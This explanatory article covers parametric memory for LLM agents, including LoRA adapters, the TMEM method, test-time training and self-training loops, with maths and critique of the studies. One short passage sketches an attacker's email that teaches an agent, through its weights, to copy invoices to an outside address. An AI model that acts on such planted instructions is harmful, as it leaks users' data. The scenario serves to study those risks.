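# Parametric memory for LLM agents: learning by weight updates within an episode, and what it means for safety

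## What is the difference between memory in the prompt and memory in the weights?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that reads text and produces the text that comes next. Its output depends on billions of numbers called weights, which the developer sets by training and then keeps fixed. An LLM agent is an LLM running in a loop. It reads a task, takes an action (a web search, an email, a line of code), reads the result and continues, sometimes for hundreds of steps.

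Agent memory is whatever lets an earlier step influence a later one. Apart from random sampling, an agent's next output depends on its context, which is the text the model reads at that moment, and on the weights that process that text. Experience can therefore affect later behaviour by returning as text in the context or by changing the weights through training. Most agents use only text and keep their weights frozen. Since 2025, researchers have built agents that also update their weights, and they call memory stored this way parametric memory, because "parameters" is another word for weights.

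The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) writes the agent's action as $a_t = \pi(o_t, m_t, \mathcal{Q})$, a function of the latest observation $o_t$, the memory system's output $m_t$ and the task $\mathcal{Q}$. With frozen weights, this function stays the same for the whole task and only its inputs change. In *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (Ren, Luo et al., 2026), the function changes too. The paper's agent, TMEM, samples its actions from $\pi_{\theta_0+\Delta_t}(\cdot \mid c_t)$, where $c_t$ is the context, $\theta_0$ is the released model's weights and $\Delta_t$ is a small correction to those weights that the agent trains as it works.

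Ren and colleagues slightly overstate the difference when they conclude that agents with frozen weights can look up what they have seen but cannot learn from it. A new line in the context also changes the next action, often drastically, and language models can learn whole new tasks from a few examples in a prompt. Whether changing the function has any benefit beyond changing its input is an empirical question that can't be answered from the notation.

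### Keeping the past as text

Suppose an agent organises a product launch over 80 steps. In step 3, it reads an email in which a client refuses Friday meetings. In step 80, it has to propose a meeting date to that client.

The simplest approach is to keep everything. The agent's whole history stays in the context, and the email is still there in step 80, word for word. The limit on this is the context window, the largest amount of text the model can read at once, which developers count in tokens (words or pieces of words). Omri, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Memory*, report that windows grew from tens of thousands of tokens to more than one million in two years. They still see three problems. Long-running agents overflow any fixed window sooner or later. The cost of reading the history grows with the square of its length, so twice the history costs about four times as much. And models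 use long texts unevenly: they tend to lose facts in the middle and do better with those near either end. (An email from step 3 of 80 is in luck here. One from step 40 would be in more danger.)

Summary memory shortens the history by rewriting it. For example, the model might condense what has happened into a page of notes every ten steps, and the agent continues from the notes alone. At step 10, the model doesn't know which details the agent will need at step 80. Later steps can't recover a dropped detail, so the Friday rule has to survive every rewrite. If it has a 95 percent chance each time (an invented figure), it has about a 70 percent chance of surviving seven rewrites.

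Retrieval memory avoids the rewriting. The agent stores its past outside the model and fetches the pieces that look relevant to the current step. In the simplest version, a program splits the history into chunks and searches them by keyword. Other systems process the history in advance. Mem0, one of ten systems that Omri and colleagues measured, has a language model turn the conversation into short facts and decide whether each one calls for adding, updating or deleting an entry. This makes the prompt in step 80 much shorter, but the model calls that build the store can cost orders of magnitude more than simple indexing.

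Retrieval can fail because the search misses a relevant memory. "Propose a date for the demo" has few words in common with "I never do Fridays", and if the search doesn't return that email, the agent behaves as though it had never arrived. The search may also return something out of date. If the client agrees to a Friday in step 50, the store contains both emails, and similarity of wording doesn't show which one still applies. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep state between tasks, cites a measurement by Yadav (2026) in which standard retrieval returned stale facts 15 to 40 percent of the time when the underlying knowledge kept changing.

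All three methods are forms of prompt-space memory. Each one puts a line of text in the context and leaves the weights unchanged, and a person can read that text.

### Writing the past into the weights

Training changes weights through gradient steps. Take one training example, the question "Which day does the client refuse?" with the answer "Friday". The model gives every possible answer a probability, and the loss, $L = -\ln p(\text{Friday})$, is large when the probability of the right answer is small. The gradient $\nabla L$ tells, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose. A gradient step moves every weight a little the other way:

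$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L$$

where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the move.

Updating billions of weights in the middle of a task takes a lot of compute. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which a team at Microsoft introduced in 2021, leaves the original weights unchanged. It adds two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, alongside a weight matrix $W$, and the model computes with $W + BA$ instead of $W$. Training changes only $B$ and $A$, which together make up the LoRA adapter. In the standard recipe, as Ren and colleagues describe it, $B$ starts at zero and $A$ starts with random values, so the adapted model is initially identical to the original.

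A toy case shows the whole mechanism. Suppose the last layer of a tiny model has to choose a weekday. The model represents the question about the client as four numbers, $x = (1, 0, 1, 0)$, and a matrix $W$ with five rows and four columns turns them into five scores, one per day from Monday to Friday. Before training the scores are equal, so each day has a probability of 20 percent. The thinnest possible adapter has a column $B$ of five numbers and a row $A$ of four: nine trainable numbers, against twenty in $W$. Let $A = (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0)$ and $B = 0$. One gradient step with a learning rate of 1 leaves $A$ as it is (its gradient is zero as long as $B$ is zero) and sets

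$$B = (-0.2,\ -0.2,\ -0.2,\ -0.2,\ 0.8)^\top$$

The score for "Friday" goes up by 0.8 and the others each go down by 0.2, which raises the probability of "Friday" from 20 percent to 40 percent. Further steps raise it more.

The adapter's nine numbers are almost half of the matrix's twenty, but the share shrinks as the matrix grows. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, common in mid-sized models, holds about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 8 (eight columns in $B$, eight rows in $A$) has 65,536, or about 0.4 percent of that.

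In the same toy model, a correction can also spread to a question where it does harm. Suppose the model represents "Which day shall we offer the client?" as $(1, 0, 0, 1)$, which shares one feature with the first question, and that the five scores for this question were also equal before the update. Half of the correction carries over, and "Friday" rises from 20 percent to 29 percent, so the agent is now more likely to offer the one day the client refuses. The answer to a question that shares no features with the first, such as $(0, 1, 0, 1)$, does not change.

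This example, with its four numbers and five weekdays, can't show how often such accidents happen in real models, which have thousands of features and many layers, and whose training text can spell out the consequence ("Never offer this client a Friday"). But the mechanism is general. A weight update shifts the answer to every question whose internal representation overlaps with the trained one. Because of this overlap, a lesson can generalise, but training on new material can also damage old knowledge (catastrophic forgetting). LoRA is also limited in how much it can change a model. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, compares it to sticky notes in a cookbook, which work for small changes but won't turn the book into a manual for repairing motorcycles.

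| | Memory in the prompt | Memory in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of writing | Anything from nothing (keep the history) to many model calls (extract and reconcile facts) | Compose the training text, then run gradient steps on it |
| Cost of reading | Each remembered token takes up context whenever the agent uses it | No context tokens, and a small extra calculation for the adapter |
| Exactness | Word for word in a full history or a stored passage; summaries lose detail | Approximate: probabilities shift, and neighbouring answers may shift with them |
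| Readable by a person | Yes | No; an inspector has to question the model and infer |
| Deletion | Simple for one line, though copies may survive elsewhere | Simple for the whole adapter, hard for one fact |

The two kinds of memory differ less in the last row than people tend to assume. Ding and colleagues point out that removing a document from a retrieval index leaves its influence in cached prompts, in summaries that drew on it and in any weights trained on it. Removing an adapter restores exactly the model the developer released, but it also deletes everything the agent wrote into the adapter, the useful facts along with the bad one.

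Some surveys classify memory differently. Hu and colleagues count a third form, latent memory, which consists of the model's internal activations. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) groups weights and cached activations together as "internal" memory, as opposed to external text. Cached activations can save a model from reading the same text twice. If we classify memory by whether experience has changed the weights, they belong with the prompt, because the model computes them from the context and leaves the weights unchanged.

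### Where the idea came from, and how long an update lasts

Researchers were training models on the data they were processing before LLM agents existed. In the 2010s they used a technique called dynamic evaluation on recurrent language models. After predicting a stretch of text, the model took a gradient step on it before moving to the next, so a name that had appeared once became easier to predict. The term test-time training goes back to Sun and colleagues (2020), who worked on image classifiers. Before classifying a picture, their model rotated it and trained briefly on predicting the rotation, a task that needs no human label. Others later applied the idea to long texts. According to Transformer, Google's Titans design of December 2024 puts a small memory module beside a frozen core model, and the module updates its own weights when the input is surprising. Ren and colleagues object that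 the earlier methods train on a whole document or context, whereas an agent should select what is worth learning.

These methods differ in how long they keep an update, which may matter more for safety than how they compute it. The shortest useful lifetime is a single input. The basic version of Sun and colleagues' method reset the weights after every picture, while an online version let the changes accumulate. An update can also last for one episode, which is one run of an agent on one task. In that case, the adapter starts at zero, changes a few times during the run and is discarded after the final answer. An update can also last for a session, a continuous conversation in which a user may set several tasks, or for as long as the product is in service. *RPMem* (2026), whose full title includes the phrase "long-term recurrent parametric memory across sessions", is meant to keep updates beyond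 a single conversation.

What follows is mainly about weight updates that last for a single episode, as in TMEM. This case is also the easiest to contain. Suppose the email in step 3 came from an attacker and taught the agent to copy every invoice to an outside address. If the adapter is discarded after step 80, the agent loses the habit, though this doesn't undo the copies already sent. If the adapter is kept for a year, the agent carries the habit into tasks unrelated to the launch, and no one can remove it by deleting a sentence from a file.

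If an agent resets after each task, its designer can argue that it is safe as long as the current prompt is clean and the current actions are authorised. Ding and colleagues point out that this argument fails once the agent keeps any kind of state, including text, because the harm may already be in what it kept. Weights add a further difficulty because they are part of the model the developer tested. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, told IBM's own magazine that "modern AI relies on static weights to build trust", and that a model which keeps learning could end up behaving differently for different users.

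### What the large assistants do in late 2026

Judging by their developers' descriptions, ChatGPT and Claude store memories as text. According to OpenAI's June 2026 post *Dreaming*, the first version of ChatGPT's memory, from April 2024, took notes during a conversation, mostly when the user asked for it. A year later OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that synthesises a memory state from past chats, and in 2026 it rebuilt the feature around this process. OpenAI says the process supplies context to new conversations and mentions no change to the weights. Users can read and correct a summary of what the process has gathered. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*, they can also see which remembered information shaped a particular answer, and edit or delete it.

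Claude's memory is even more plainly a set of notes. According to Anthropic's help page, Claude saves memories during a chat and keeps a separate memory for each project. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* reported in August 2026 that users can open all saved memories as files listed in the settings. Developers who build agents on Claude get a similar arrangement. Anthropic's documentation lists commands that let the model view, create, edit, rename and delete files in a memory folder.

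Such features don't change the model's weights. According to Transformer, telling a deployed model that it did a good job has no effect on them either. Business customers can buy a modified model (Google, for instance, lets them fit LoRA adapters to its Gemini models), but somebody has to set up that training job, and the model doesn't update its own weights between messages. As of late November 2026, no large developer appears to have announced a product whose weights change while a customer is using it.

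Google has come closest in published research. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes a "sleep" framework that Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni of Google Research presented on 27 October 2026. While in use, the model holds new information in fast short-term components. At scheduled times it stops taking input, distils that information into spare low-rank parts of the network, and then trains on practice data it generates. In one test the model learned to translate into a series of unfamiliar languages and lost almost none of its ability in the earlier ones, whereas ordinary fine-tuning caused it to forget them. The framework is still research, but if Google ever ships it, the updates would be long-lived.

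Headlines about models that rewrite themselves also need careful reading. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) covers an experiment in which an open model with 27 billion weights edited some of them and raised its score on held-out maths problems from 57.2 to 63.8 percent. This was the best result from eight reported sessions, and in five of the eight the model ended by withdrawing its edit. The aim was to improve the maths score rather than to remember past experience, and each session started from the original weights, so nothing accumulated.

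Some people at the leading laboratories expected more progress by now on continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning after release. In forecasts collected by Transformer, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in August 2025 that his company had some evidence the problem is "not as difficult as it seems", and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had argued in June 2025 that the lack of continual learning was a huge obstacle and would remain one for several years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now heads Safe Superintelligence, later agreed with him about its importance. With 2026 nearly over, the weights of the assistants people use are still frozen. Whether Douglas was wrong depends on what counts as "satisfying". Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thinks scaling up existing systems will produce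 something indistinguishable from human learning. If he is right, good notes and a long context window might be enough.

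## How does an agent write its experience into its weights during an episode?

Ren and colleagues at Alibaba and Peking University published TMEM on 3 June 2026. They built it on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, two open Alibaba models with about four and eight billion weights. While the agent works, its weights stay fixed and its history accumulates in the context. When the history gets too long, the agent writes questions and answers about what has happened, trains its adapter on them, deletes the history and continues working with the changed model.

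### One cycle

One of the tests gives the agent several unrelated questions and a search tool. One example has four questions, including which colour Dutch people wear on Koningsdag and which loose adaptation of *Romeo and Juliet* James Gunn wrote in 1996. The agent searches for one answer at a time, and every query and result goes into its context.

In this test the context budget is 8,192 tokens. When the history exceeds it, the software around the model appends a fixed request for question-answer pairs based on the session. The answers must be short and explicitly supported by the history. There should be many pairs if the session is full of facts, and an empty list if it has no usable evidence. The pairs may also hold lessons. In the example, one pair gives orange as the Dutch colour and another advises searching for a single question at a time.

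The software then trains the adapter on the pairs and empties the context, leaving only the task and its four questions. The agent no longer has a list of the answers it has found, so it must recall "orange" from the adapter to include it in the final answer and avoid searching for it again.

In the notation of the previous section, the agent draws each output from $\pi_{\theta_0+\Delta_t}(\cdot \mid c_t)$. The context $c_t$ consists of the task $q$, the history $h_t$ since the last memory write and any memory $m_t$ that the agent keeps as text. Between writes the history grows and $\Delta_t$ stays the same. At a write, the model reads the same context plus the request for pairs, and its output $a$ becomes the update text. The next state depends on the kind of agent:

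$$(m, \Delta, h) \leftarrow \begin{cases} (\varnothing,\ \mathcal{T}(\Delta, a),\ \varnothing) & \text{TMEM} \\ (a,\ \Delta,\ \varnothing) & \text{summary-only agent} \end{cases}$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the training procedure. A summary-only agent is the same system with $\Delta$ fixed at zero. In principle this allows a controlled comparison, because the two agents can share a model and a schedule and differ only in what they write and where they store it.

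### One pair, from the chat to the final answer

Two of the other tests involve no tools. In LoCoMo, a benchmark of ten very long conversations, the agent reads a stored chat piece by piece, writes to memory as it goes, and answers a question at the end. One question is what a charity race raised awareness for. The chat mentions a race that a woman called Melanie ran, and the model wrote a pair from that passage with the question "What charity event did Melanie participate in last Saturday?" and the answer "A charity race for mental health".

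Once the agent has trained on this pair, the chat disappears from the context. At the end, the agent correctly answers "Mental health". The final question is about the purpose of the race, while the training question was about which event it was, so the adapter has done more than store a reply to a fixed prompt.

This is an easy case, though, because the words "mental health" occur in at least four of the pairs printed for this conversation. Ren and colleagues also don't show what the model would have answered without the update. The pair puts "last Saturday" into the weights without the date that accompanied it in the chat, so an agent that relied on this pair alone couldn't work out when Melanie ran. This question doesn't expose that flaw.

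It is unclear how much text TMEM discards. Under the update rule above, it keeps none after a write. But the prompt template for the two conversation tests has a slot for the pairs from earlier writes, so a text copy must exist at least while the model composes new ones. The caption to the charity-race example calls the earlier pairs "retrieved memory QA pairs". If the agent could also read them when it gave its final answer, its memory would not be entirely in the weights. The equations rule this out, and the caption may just be loosely worded.

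Some outside evidence suggests that weights can work as memory on their own under some conditions. In *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs*, Suri and Manocha (2026) rebuilt TMEM as a baseline for their own method and tested it with the adapter as its only memory. With Qwen3-4B, it answered 43.3 percent of their LoCoMo questions correctly, as graded by a language model, compared with 3.9 percent for the same model with no memory.

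The model must see the final question while it writes the pairs. The prompt template in the TMEM paper includes the question, and Suri and Manocha also included it in the version that scored 43.3 percent. When they withheld the question, accuracy fell to 10.0 percent on LoCoMo. On LongMemEval-S, a benchmark with much longer chat histories, accuracy was 36.4 percent with the question and 9.2 percent without it.

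Whether this counts against TMEM depends on how the agent is used. An agent that has to find four answers is given its task at the start, so it makes sense for it to take notes with that task in mind. A chat assistant can't predict in March what its user will ask in June, so the lower figures are the relevant ones for it. An adapter that depends on the question also has to be rebuilt for every new question, which is more like rereading the conversation than remembering it.

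These numbers come from competitors, who used a slightly larger adapter (rank 8) and apparently skipped the reinforcement learning stage described below. The numbers also vary a lot between models. On LoCoMo, access to the question raised accuracy from 4.4 to 15.6 percent with Gemma-2-2B and from 5.6 to 17.8 percent with Mistral-7B. On LongMemEval-S, it didn't help Gemma (4.6 percent without the question, 3.5 with it). It is unclear why Qwen3-4B gains so much more. Since Qwen3-4B is one of the two models that Ren's team used, their results may not carry over to other models.

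### Why questions and answers?

Ren and colleagues tried three kinds of update text with Qwen3-4B. They scored the answers by F1, which measures word overlap between the agent's answer and the reference answer. For example, the reference for a question about one speaker's summer plans is "researching adoption agencies", and the agent answered "researching adoption with an agency that supports LGBTQ+ families". The reference has three words, the answer has nine, and they share two, so F1 is $2 \times 2/(3+9)$, or 33 percent, even though most people would accept the answer. It scores zero on exact match, a stricter measure.

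| Update text | LoCoMo, F1 | LongMemEval-S, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw history | 21.19 | 10.37 |
| Free-form summary | 24.86 | 35.44 |
| Question-answer pairs | 25.72 | 41.24 |

On LongMemEval-S, raw text does badly, and question-answer pairs beat summaries by almost six points. On LoCoMo, summaries come within a point of pairs. The paper's explanation is that pairs have the same structure as the questions the agent will face later, and that many LongMemEval-S questions need one precise fact from a long history. This is plausible because, as in the toy model of the previous section, an update carries over to inputs that the model represents similarly, and a trained question resembles a test question more closely than a line of narrative does.

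However, a model that writes pairs also chooses what to write about, and in these tests it can see the final question when it chooses. Using raw text involves no such choice, so the 31-point difference between the first row and the last reflects both selection and format. Selection could account for a large part of the difference, given how much seeing the question mattered in the rebuilt version. Only the gap between summaries and pairs isolates the effect of format, assuming the summaries came from a similar prompt.

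### What the training step changes

Each layer of a model like Qwen3-4B has two parts. Attention moves information between words, and the feed-forward network then processes each word's representation separately. TMEM puts adapters only on the feed-forward matrices of the last four layers. Qwen3-4B has 36 layers, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), so the first 32 keep the weights Alibaba released.

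The number of trained weights follows from the model's dimensions, which are in the configuration file on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A word's representation has 2,560 numbers. Two of the three feed-forward matrices expand it to 9,728 numbers, and the third brings it back to 2,560. TMEM's adapters have rank 6, so each $B$ has six columns and as many rows as its matrix has outputs. The agent trains $B$ and leaves $A$ frozen, which makes

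$$(9{,}728 + 9{,}728 + 2{,}560) \times 6 \times 4 = 528{,}384$$

trained weights, or about 0.013 percent of four billion. At two bytes per number, everything the agent has written into its weights during an episode fits into roughly one megabyte.

The frozen $A$ restricts these weights further. For an input $x$, the adapter adds $B(Ax)$ to the output of its matrix. $A$ reduces $x$ to six numbers, and $B$ turns them into a correction. Training can change how $B$ uses the six numbers but not how $A$ computes them, so every pair the agent trains on goes through the same reduction in each of the twelve matrices.

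The agent makes five passes over the new pairs in batches of 16, using plain stochastic gradient descent (the update rule from the previous section, applied to one batch at a time) with a learning rate of 0.0005. A write with 16 or fewer pairs therefore takes five gradient steps. Each write starts from the $B$ that the previous write left, so the updates accumulate, but the rule doesn't include further training on earlier pairs.

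How often this happens depends on the context budget. Suri and Manocha put the average LoCoMo history at about 24,000 tokens and the average LongMemEval-S history at about 109,000. With TMEM's budgets of 4,096 and 12,288 tokens, this comes to about six writes and nine writes per episode. In their rebuilt version, the model made 5.9 calls and 31 gradient steps per LoCoMo conversation when it wrote without sight of the question, close to five steps per write. An entire conversation thus enters the weights in about thirty steps. (For the version that sees the question they report 107.5 calls per rebuild. This is suspiciously close to 18 times 5.9, and their test has 180 questions on what are presumably the ten LoCoMo conversations, so the figure may be a total over 18 rebuilds.)

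Ren and colleagues found that performance peaked at a budget of 4,096 tokens on LoCoMo and 12,288 on LongMemEval-S, and was lower with smaller or larger budgets. They think a small budget forces the model to condense too often and lose details, while a large one leaves it too much text to extract good pairs from. The amount of training may also be a cause. Halving the budget doubles the number of writes and, because the updates accumulate, can also double the number of gradient steps. An experiment that kept the total number of steps constant would separate the two explanations.

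TMEM's main results use these peak values, and the paper describes no separate data for choosing them. Choosing a setting by its score on the test questions tends to make the reported score a little too high. With a broad peak the effect is probably small, but TMEM's margins over other memories on LoCoMo are sometimes small too.

### Starting from the model's strongest directions

Because $A$ never changes during an episode, a good deal depends on which six numbers it picks out. Ordinary LoRA fills $A$ with random values. TMEM takes it from the matrix $W$ that the adapter corrects, using the singular value decomposition

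$$W = U \Sigma V^\top$$

which exists for every matrix. The columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions in the space of inputs. The singular values, which stand on the diagonal of $\Sigma$ in descending order, give the factor by which $W$ amplifies an input along each direction. TMEM sets $A_0 = \Sigma_r V_r^\top$. In words, the six rows of $A$ are the six directions that $W$ amplifies most, each multiplied by its singular value. $B$ still starts at zero.

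The paper supports this choice with a theorem. Suppose there is an ideal change $\Delta^*$ to the matrix for the task at hand. With a fixed $A$, the adapter can produce only changes of the form $BA$, and even the best $B$ leaves an error of

$$\mathcal{E}(A) = \min_B \lVert \Delta^* - BA \rVert_F^2$$

where the double bars with the subscript $F$ and the square mean "add up the squares of all entries". The best $B$ reproduces the part of $\Delta^*$ that acts on the six directions in $A$ and misses everything else. If the six strongest directions capture a share $\rho_r$ of the ideal change, measured in the same squared units, the error is

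$$\mathcal{E}(A_{\text{SVD}}) = (1-\rho_r)\lVert \Delta^* \rVert_F^2$$

A random $A$ has no preferred directions. By symmetry, $r$ random directions in a space of $d_{\text{in}}$ dimensions capture a share of $r/d_{\text{in}}$ on average, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{E}(A_{\text{rand}})] = \left(1-\frac{r}{d_{\text{in}}}\right)\lVert \Delta^* \rVert_F^2$$

The theorem states that the first error is no larger than the second, assuming $\rho_r \geq r/d_{\text{in}}$. Comparing the two formulas shows that the assumption and the conclusion are the same inequality. The mathematics is right, but it doesn't establish whether the strongest directions are the useful ones, because it assumes they are at least as useful as random ones.

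It also doesn't promise much of a gain. For the matrices with 2,560 inputs, a random start captures 6/2,560 of the ideal change, or about 0.23 percent. Suppose the singular start captures 5 percent (an invented figure), more than twenty times as much. Both adapters still miss nearly all of the ideal change, with an error of 99.8 percent for the random start and 95 percent for the singular start. They could still store a few facts, since many different changes to a matrix can produce the same answer, but in that case the distance to one ideal change isn't a good measure of a memory.

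Ren and colleagues argue that the assumption holds comfortably in practice, because fine-tuning tends to change a model along its leading singular directions. They cite a 2021 paper on the "intrinsic dimensionality" of fine-tuning, but that concept concerns how few dimensions a change needs, rather than which ones. Other researchers disagree about which directions to use. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (2024) describes PiSSA, which starts from the largest singular components to learn faster, and MiLoRA, which starts from the smallest to leave the model's important features alone. If the reasoning behind MiLoRA is correct, TMEM writes its memories where they are most likely to disturb what the model already knows.

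In the experiment on this point, the singular start did win. F1 rose from 24.26 to 25.72 on LoCoMo and from 38.54 to 41.24 on LongMemEval-S, compared with a random start, and exact match rose by a little over three points on each. These are respectable gains, several times the run-to-run variation in the main results. But the two starts differ in size as well as direction. When the agent takes a gradient step on $B$, the product $\Delta = BA$ changes by

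$$-\eta\, G A^\top A$$

where $G$ is the gradient with respect to $\Delta$. $A$ appears twice, so its scale counts squared. In the toy model of the previous section, one step with a learning rate of 1 raised the score for "Friday" by 0.8. With TMEM's learning rate of 0.0005, it would have raised the score by 0.0004. If $A$ were ten times as large, the same step would raise it by 0.04, which is a hundred times as much.

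Starting from large singular values can therefore act like a higher learning rate. The paper presents this as a further advantage, since the most important directions get the largest steps. It also understates the corresponding factor for the random start. For random entries with variance $\sigma^2$, it puts the factor near $\sigma^2 r$, but for a matrix with six long rows the factor is close to $\sigma^2 d_{\text{in}}$, more than four hundred times as large. The random start may just have learned too slowly, because all its other settings were defaults that Ren's team had chosen for the singular start.

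In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) compared plain LoRA with nine variants meant to improve on it, including PiSSA and MiLoRA, on models with 0.6 to 13 billion weights. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each method, all ten reached nearly the same peak performance, within one or two percent. In one comparison, the best rate for PiSSA was about a tenth of the best rate for plain LoRA, so testing both at a single rate would have unfairly favoured one of them. They also reviewed 64 earlier papers on LoRA variants and found that 46 had used a fixed learning rate.

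Lee and colleagues' result doesn't transfer directly to TMEM, because they trained on tens of thousands of examples, whereas TMEM takes about five steps per write. With so few steps, a start that only speeds up learning is worth more. Still, rerunning the random start at several higher learning rates would take little compute, and without that check the gain could come from the directions, the step size or both.

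The same caution applies to the decision to freeze $A$. When Ren and colleagues trained $A$ along with $B$, F1 rose by only 0.17 points on LoCoMo and 0.27 on LongMemEval-S, less than the variation between runs. They conclude that the singular directions already cover most of what a short update needs. But $A$ would hardly have moved whatever directions it started with, because its gradient is proportional to $B$, which starts at zero and has only a few steps to grow. Freezing $A$ is a sensible way to train fewer parameters here, but the experiment doesn't show that $A$ points in the right directions.

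### Rewarding the model for what it writes

So far the base weights $\theta_0$ have been those of the released Qwen model, which nobody trained to write update text. In a second stage, before the agent goes into use, reinforcement learning adjusts $\theta_0$. The agent attempts a whole task, including the memory writes, and receives a reward $R$ for its final answer. Training then makes the outputs that led to high rewards more likely. Ren's team used GRPO, which has the model try each task several times (here, eight) and reinforces the attempts that did better than the group's average. They ran 200 updates with 64 tasks each.

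Within a single attempt, $\theta_0$ stays fixed and only the adapter changes. Between attempts, $\theta_0$ moves and the adapter starts again from zero. The estimated gradient for $\theta_0$ is, in condensed form,

$$\nabla_{\theta_0} J \approx \mathbb{E}\left[ R \sum_t \nabla_{\theta_0} \log \pi_{\theta_0 + \mathrm{sg}(\Delta_t)}(a_t \mid c_t) \right]$$

where the sum runs over everything the model wrote during the episode. This includes the search queries and the final answer, and it also includes the question-answer pairs. If pairs of a certain kind tend to precede correct answers, the model becomes more likely to write such pairs, although nobody has labelled any pair as good or bad. It learns what is worth remembering from whether it succeeded later.

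The symbol $\mathrm{sg}$ stands for "stop-gradient", an instruction to treat $\Delta_t$ as a constant. This is a simplification, because $\Delta_t$ depends on $\theta_0$ in two ways. First, the model with weights $\theta_0 + \Delta_t$ wrote the text of the pairs. The sum accounts for this because the pairs are among the outputs it covers. Second, the base weights affect the training on the pairs. The formula ignores this effect, although a model with slightly different base weights would compute different gradients from the same text and end up with a different adapter.

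With a single gradient step and no low-rank restriction, the missing piece is easy to write down. If $\Delta_1 = -\eta \nabla L(\theta_0)$, the weights after the step are $\theta_0 + \Delta_1$, and their derivative with respect to $\theta_0$ is

$$I - \eta \nabla^2 L(\theta_0)$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $\nabla^2 L$ is the rate at which the slope of the loss changes. Stopping the gradient keeps $I$ and drops the rest. Training can thus teach the model to write better pairs and to act better with an adapter in place, but it gives no direct signal about which $\theta_0$ would make a gradient step more effective. Ren's team expects the reward to favour base models that are easy to specialise through a few updates. It may do so, but only indirectly.

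*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) keeps the term that TMEM drops. It trains a model's starting weights to give a low loss after the updates that the model makes while reading. This requires differentiating through those updates, which involves gradients of gradients. According to the paper, modern software can compute these with little overhead. The updates train on predicting the next word of the text, so each step has a loss to differentiate. In TMEM, the model samples its pairs as text, and no derivative passes through the choice of a word. TMEM would therefore still need some form of reinforcement learning for the pairs even if it restored the missing term.

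The idea of rewarding a model for writing its own training text predates TMEM by about a year. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) gave a model a passage, had it write the passage's implications, trained a LoRA adapter on them, and then asked it questions about the passage without showing it the text. The accuracy of its answers was the reward for the implications it had written. After reinforcement learning, updates on this self-written text raised accuracy on questions from the SQuAD reading test from 33.5 to 47.0 percent. They made a similar simplification, treating the reward as fixed with respect to the weights.

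Zweiger and colleagues also found GRPO and a related algorithm, PPO, unstable, so they switched to a simpler procedure that samples several texts, keeps those that improved the model and trains on them in the ordinary way. Ren's team used GRPO and reports no such difficulty. One would have expected Ren's team to have more trouble, since in the MIT set-up each text leads directly to one update and one score. In a LoCoMo-sized episode, a single reward at the end covers about six memory writes, each with many pairs, so it's unclear which writes helped.

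Reinforcement learning raised TMEM's F1 by about five points on both conversation benchmarks, against roughly three for the summary and retrieval agents after the same training. Ren and colleagues take this as a sign that the training helps more when the memory can change the weights. But the reward trains the final answers as well as the writing of pairs, and they don't report a run that trains only the answers, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better pairs. The model also sees the final question while it writes the pairs, so it may have learned mainly to spot the answer and write it down. Comparing the pairs from before and after training would help to settle this. The paper's online listing links to no trained models, so unless the models are available elsewhere, an outsider would have to repeat the reinforcement learning first.

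## What else can drive the updates, and what happens when an agent trains on its own text?

TMEM trains on question-answer pairs that the model writes for that purpose. Other systems train on existing text, such as the agent's last message or a user's question. Others use a second network that reads a document or conversation and outputs an adapter, with no gradient steps at run time.

### Training on the running episode

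In *No Time Like the Present*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese video company Kuaishou address a different problem from TMEM's. Long-running agents often get stuck, returning to places they have already searched or repeating actions that have already failed. The team tries to prevent this by updating the agent's weights every five steps, a method they call agentic test-time training (aTTT). Each update takes two gradient steps on a rank-8 adapter, which is reset to zero at the end of the episode. The history stays in the context, so the adapter supplements it rather than replacing it.

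They tried three kinds of update text:

- the agent's own latest message, with its reasoning and the action it chose
- the environment's latest observation, word for word
- a short progress note on the episode so far, which the base model writes on request

The first two cover only the most recent step, so with an update every five steps, four out of five messages or observations never enter the weights.

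One of the tests is ALFWorld, a set of 140 text-based household tasks with a limit of 50 steps each. In one task, the agent has to put two bars of soap in a bin. Without any training, Qwen3.5-9B picks up the first bar, tries to take the second and gets the reply "Nothing happens." It puts the first bar back, picks up the second, puts that one back too, and repeats this until the steps run out, without ever visiting the bin. The agent with aTTT takes the same first eight steps, then carries the first bar to the bin and finishes the task at step 14.

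### The self-training loop

It isn't obvious that a model can learn anything from its own output. Suppose it samples a text $x$ from its own probabilities and then takes a gradient step on $x$ in the same context. On average, the step is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x)\right] = \sum_x \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

This is because the probabilities of all possible texts add up to 1 whatever the weights are. Any single step still changes the model, but the direction depends on which text the model happens to sample.

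aTTT escapes this result because it leaves out the context. The agent writes its message after reading the whole history, but the loss covers the message alone. A gradient step therefore moves some of what the history contributed to the message into the weights. If the message mentions soap on the countertop, the model becomes more likely to bring up the countertop later, when the original observation lies far back in the context.

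The updated model then writes the next message, which may become the text for the next update. Each round adds something new while the agent keeps discovering things, but when it is stuck, each round trains on much the same message as the last. The loss doesn't depend on whether the action worked, so training also reinforces failed plans.

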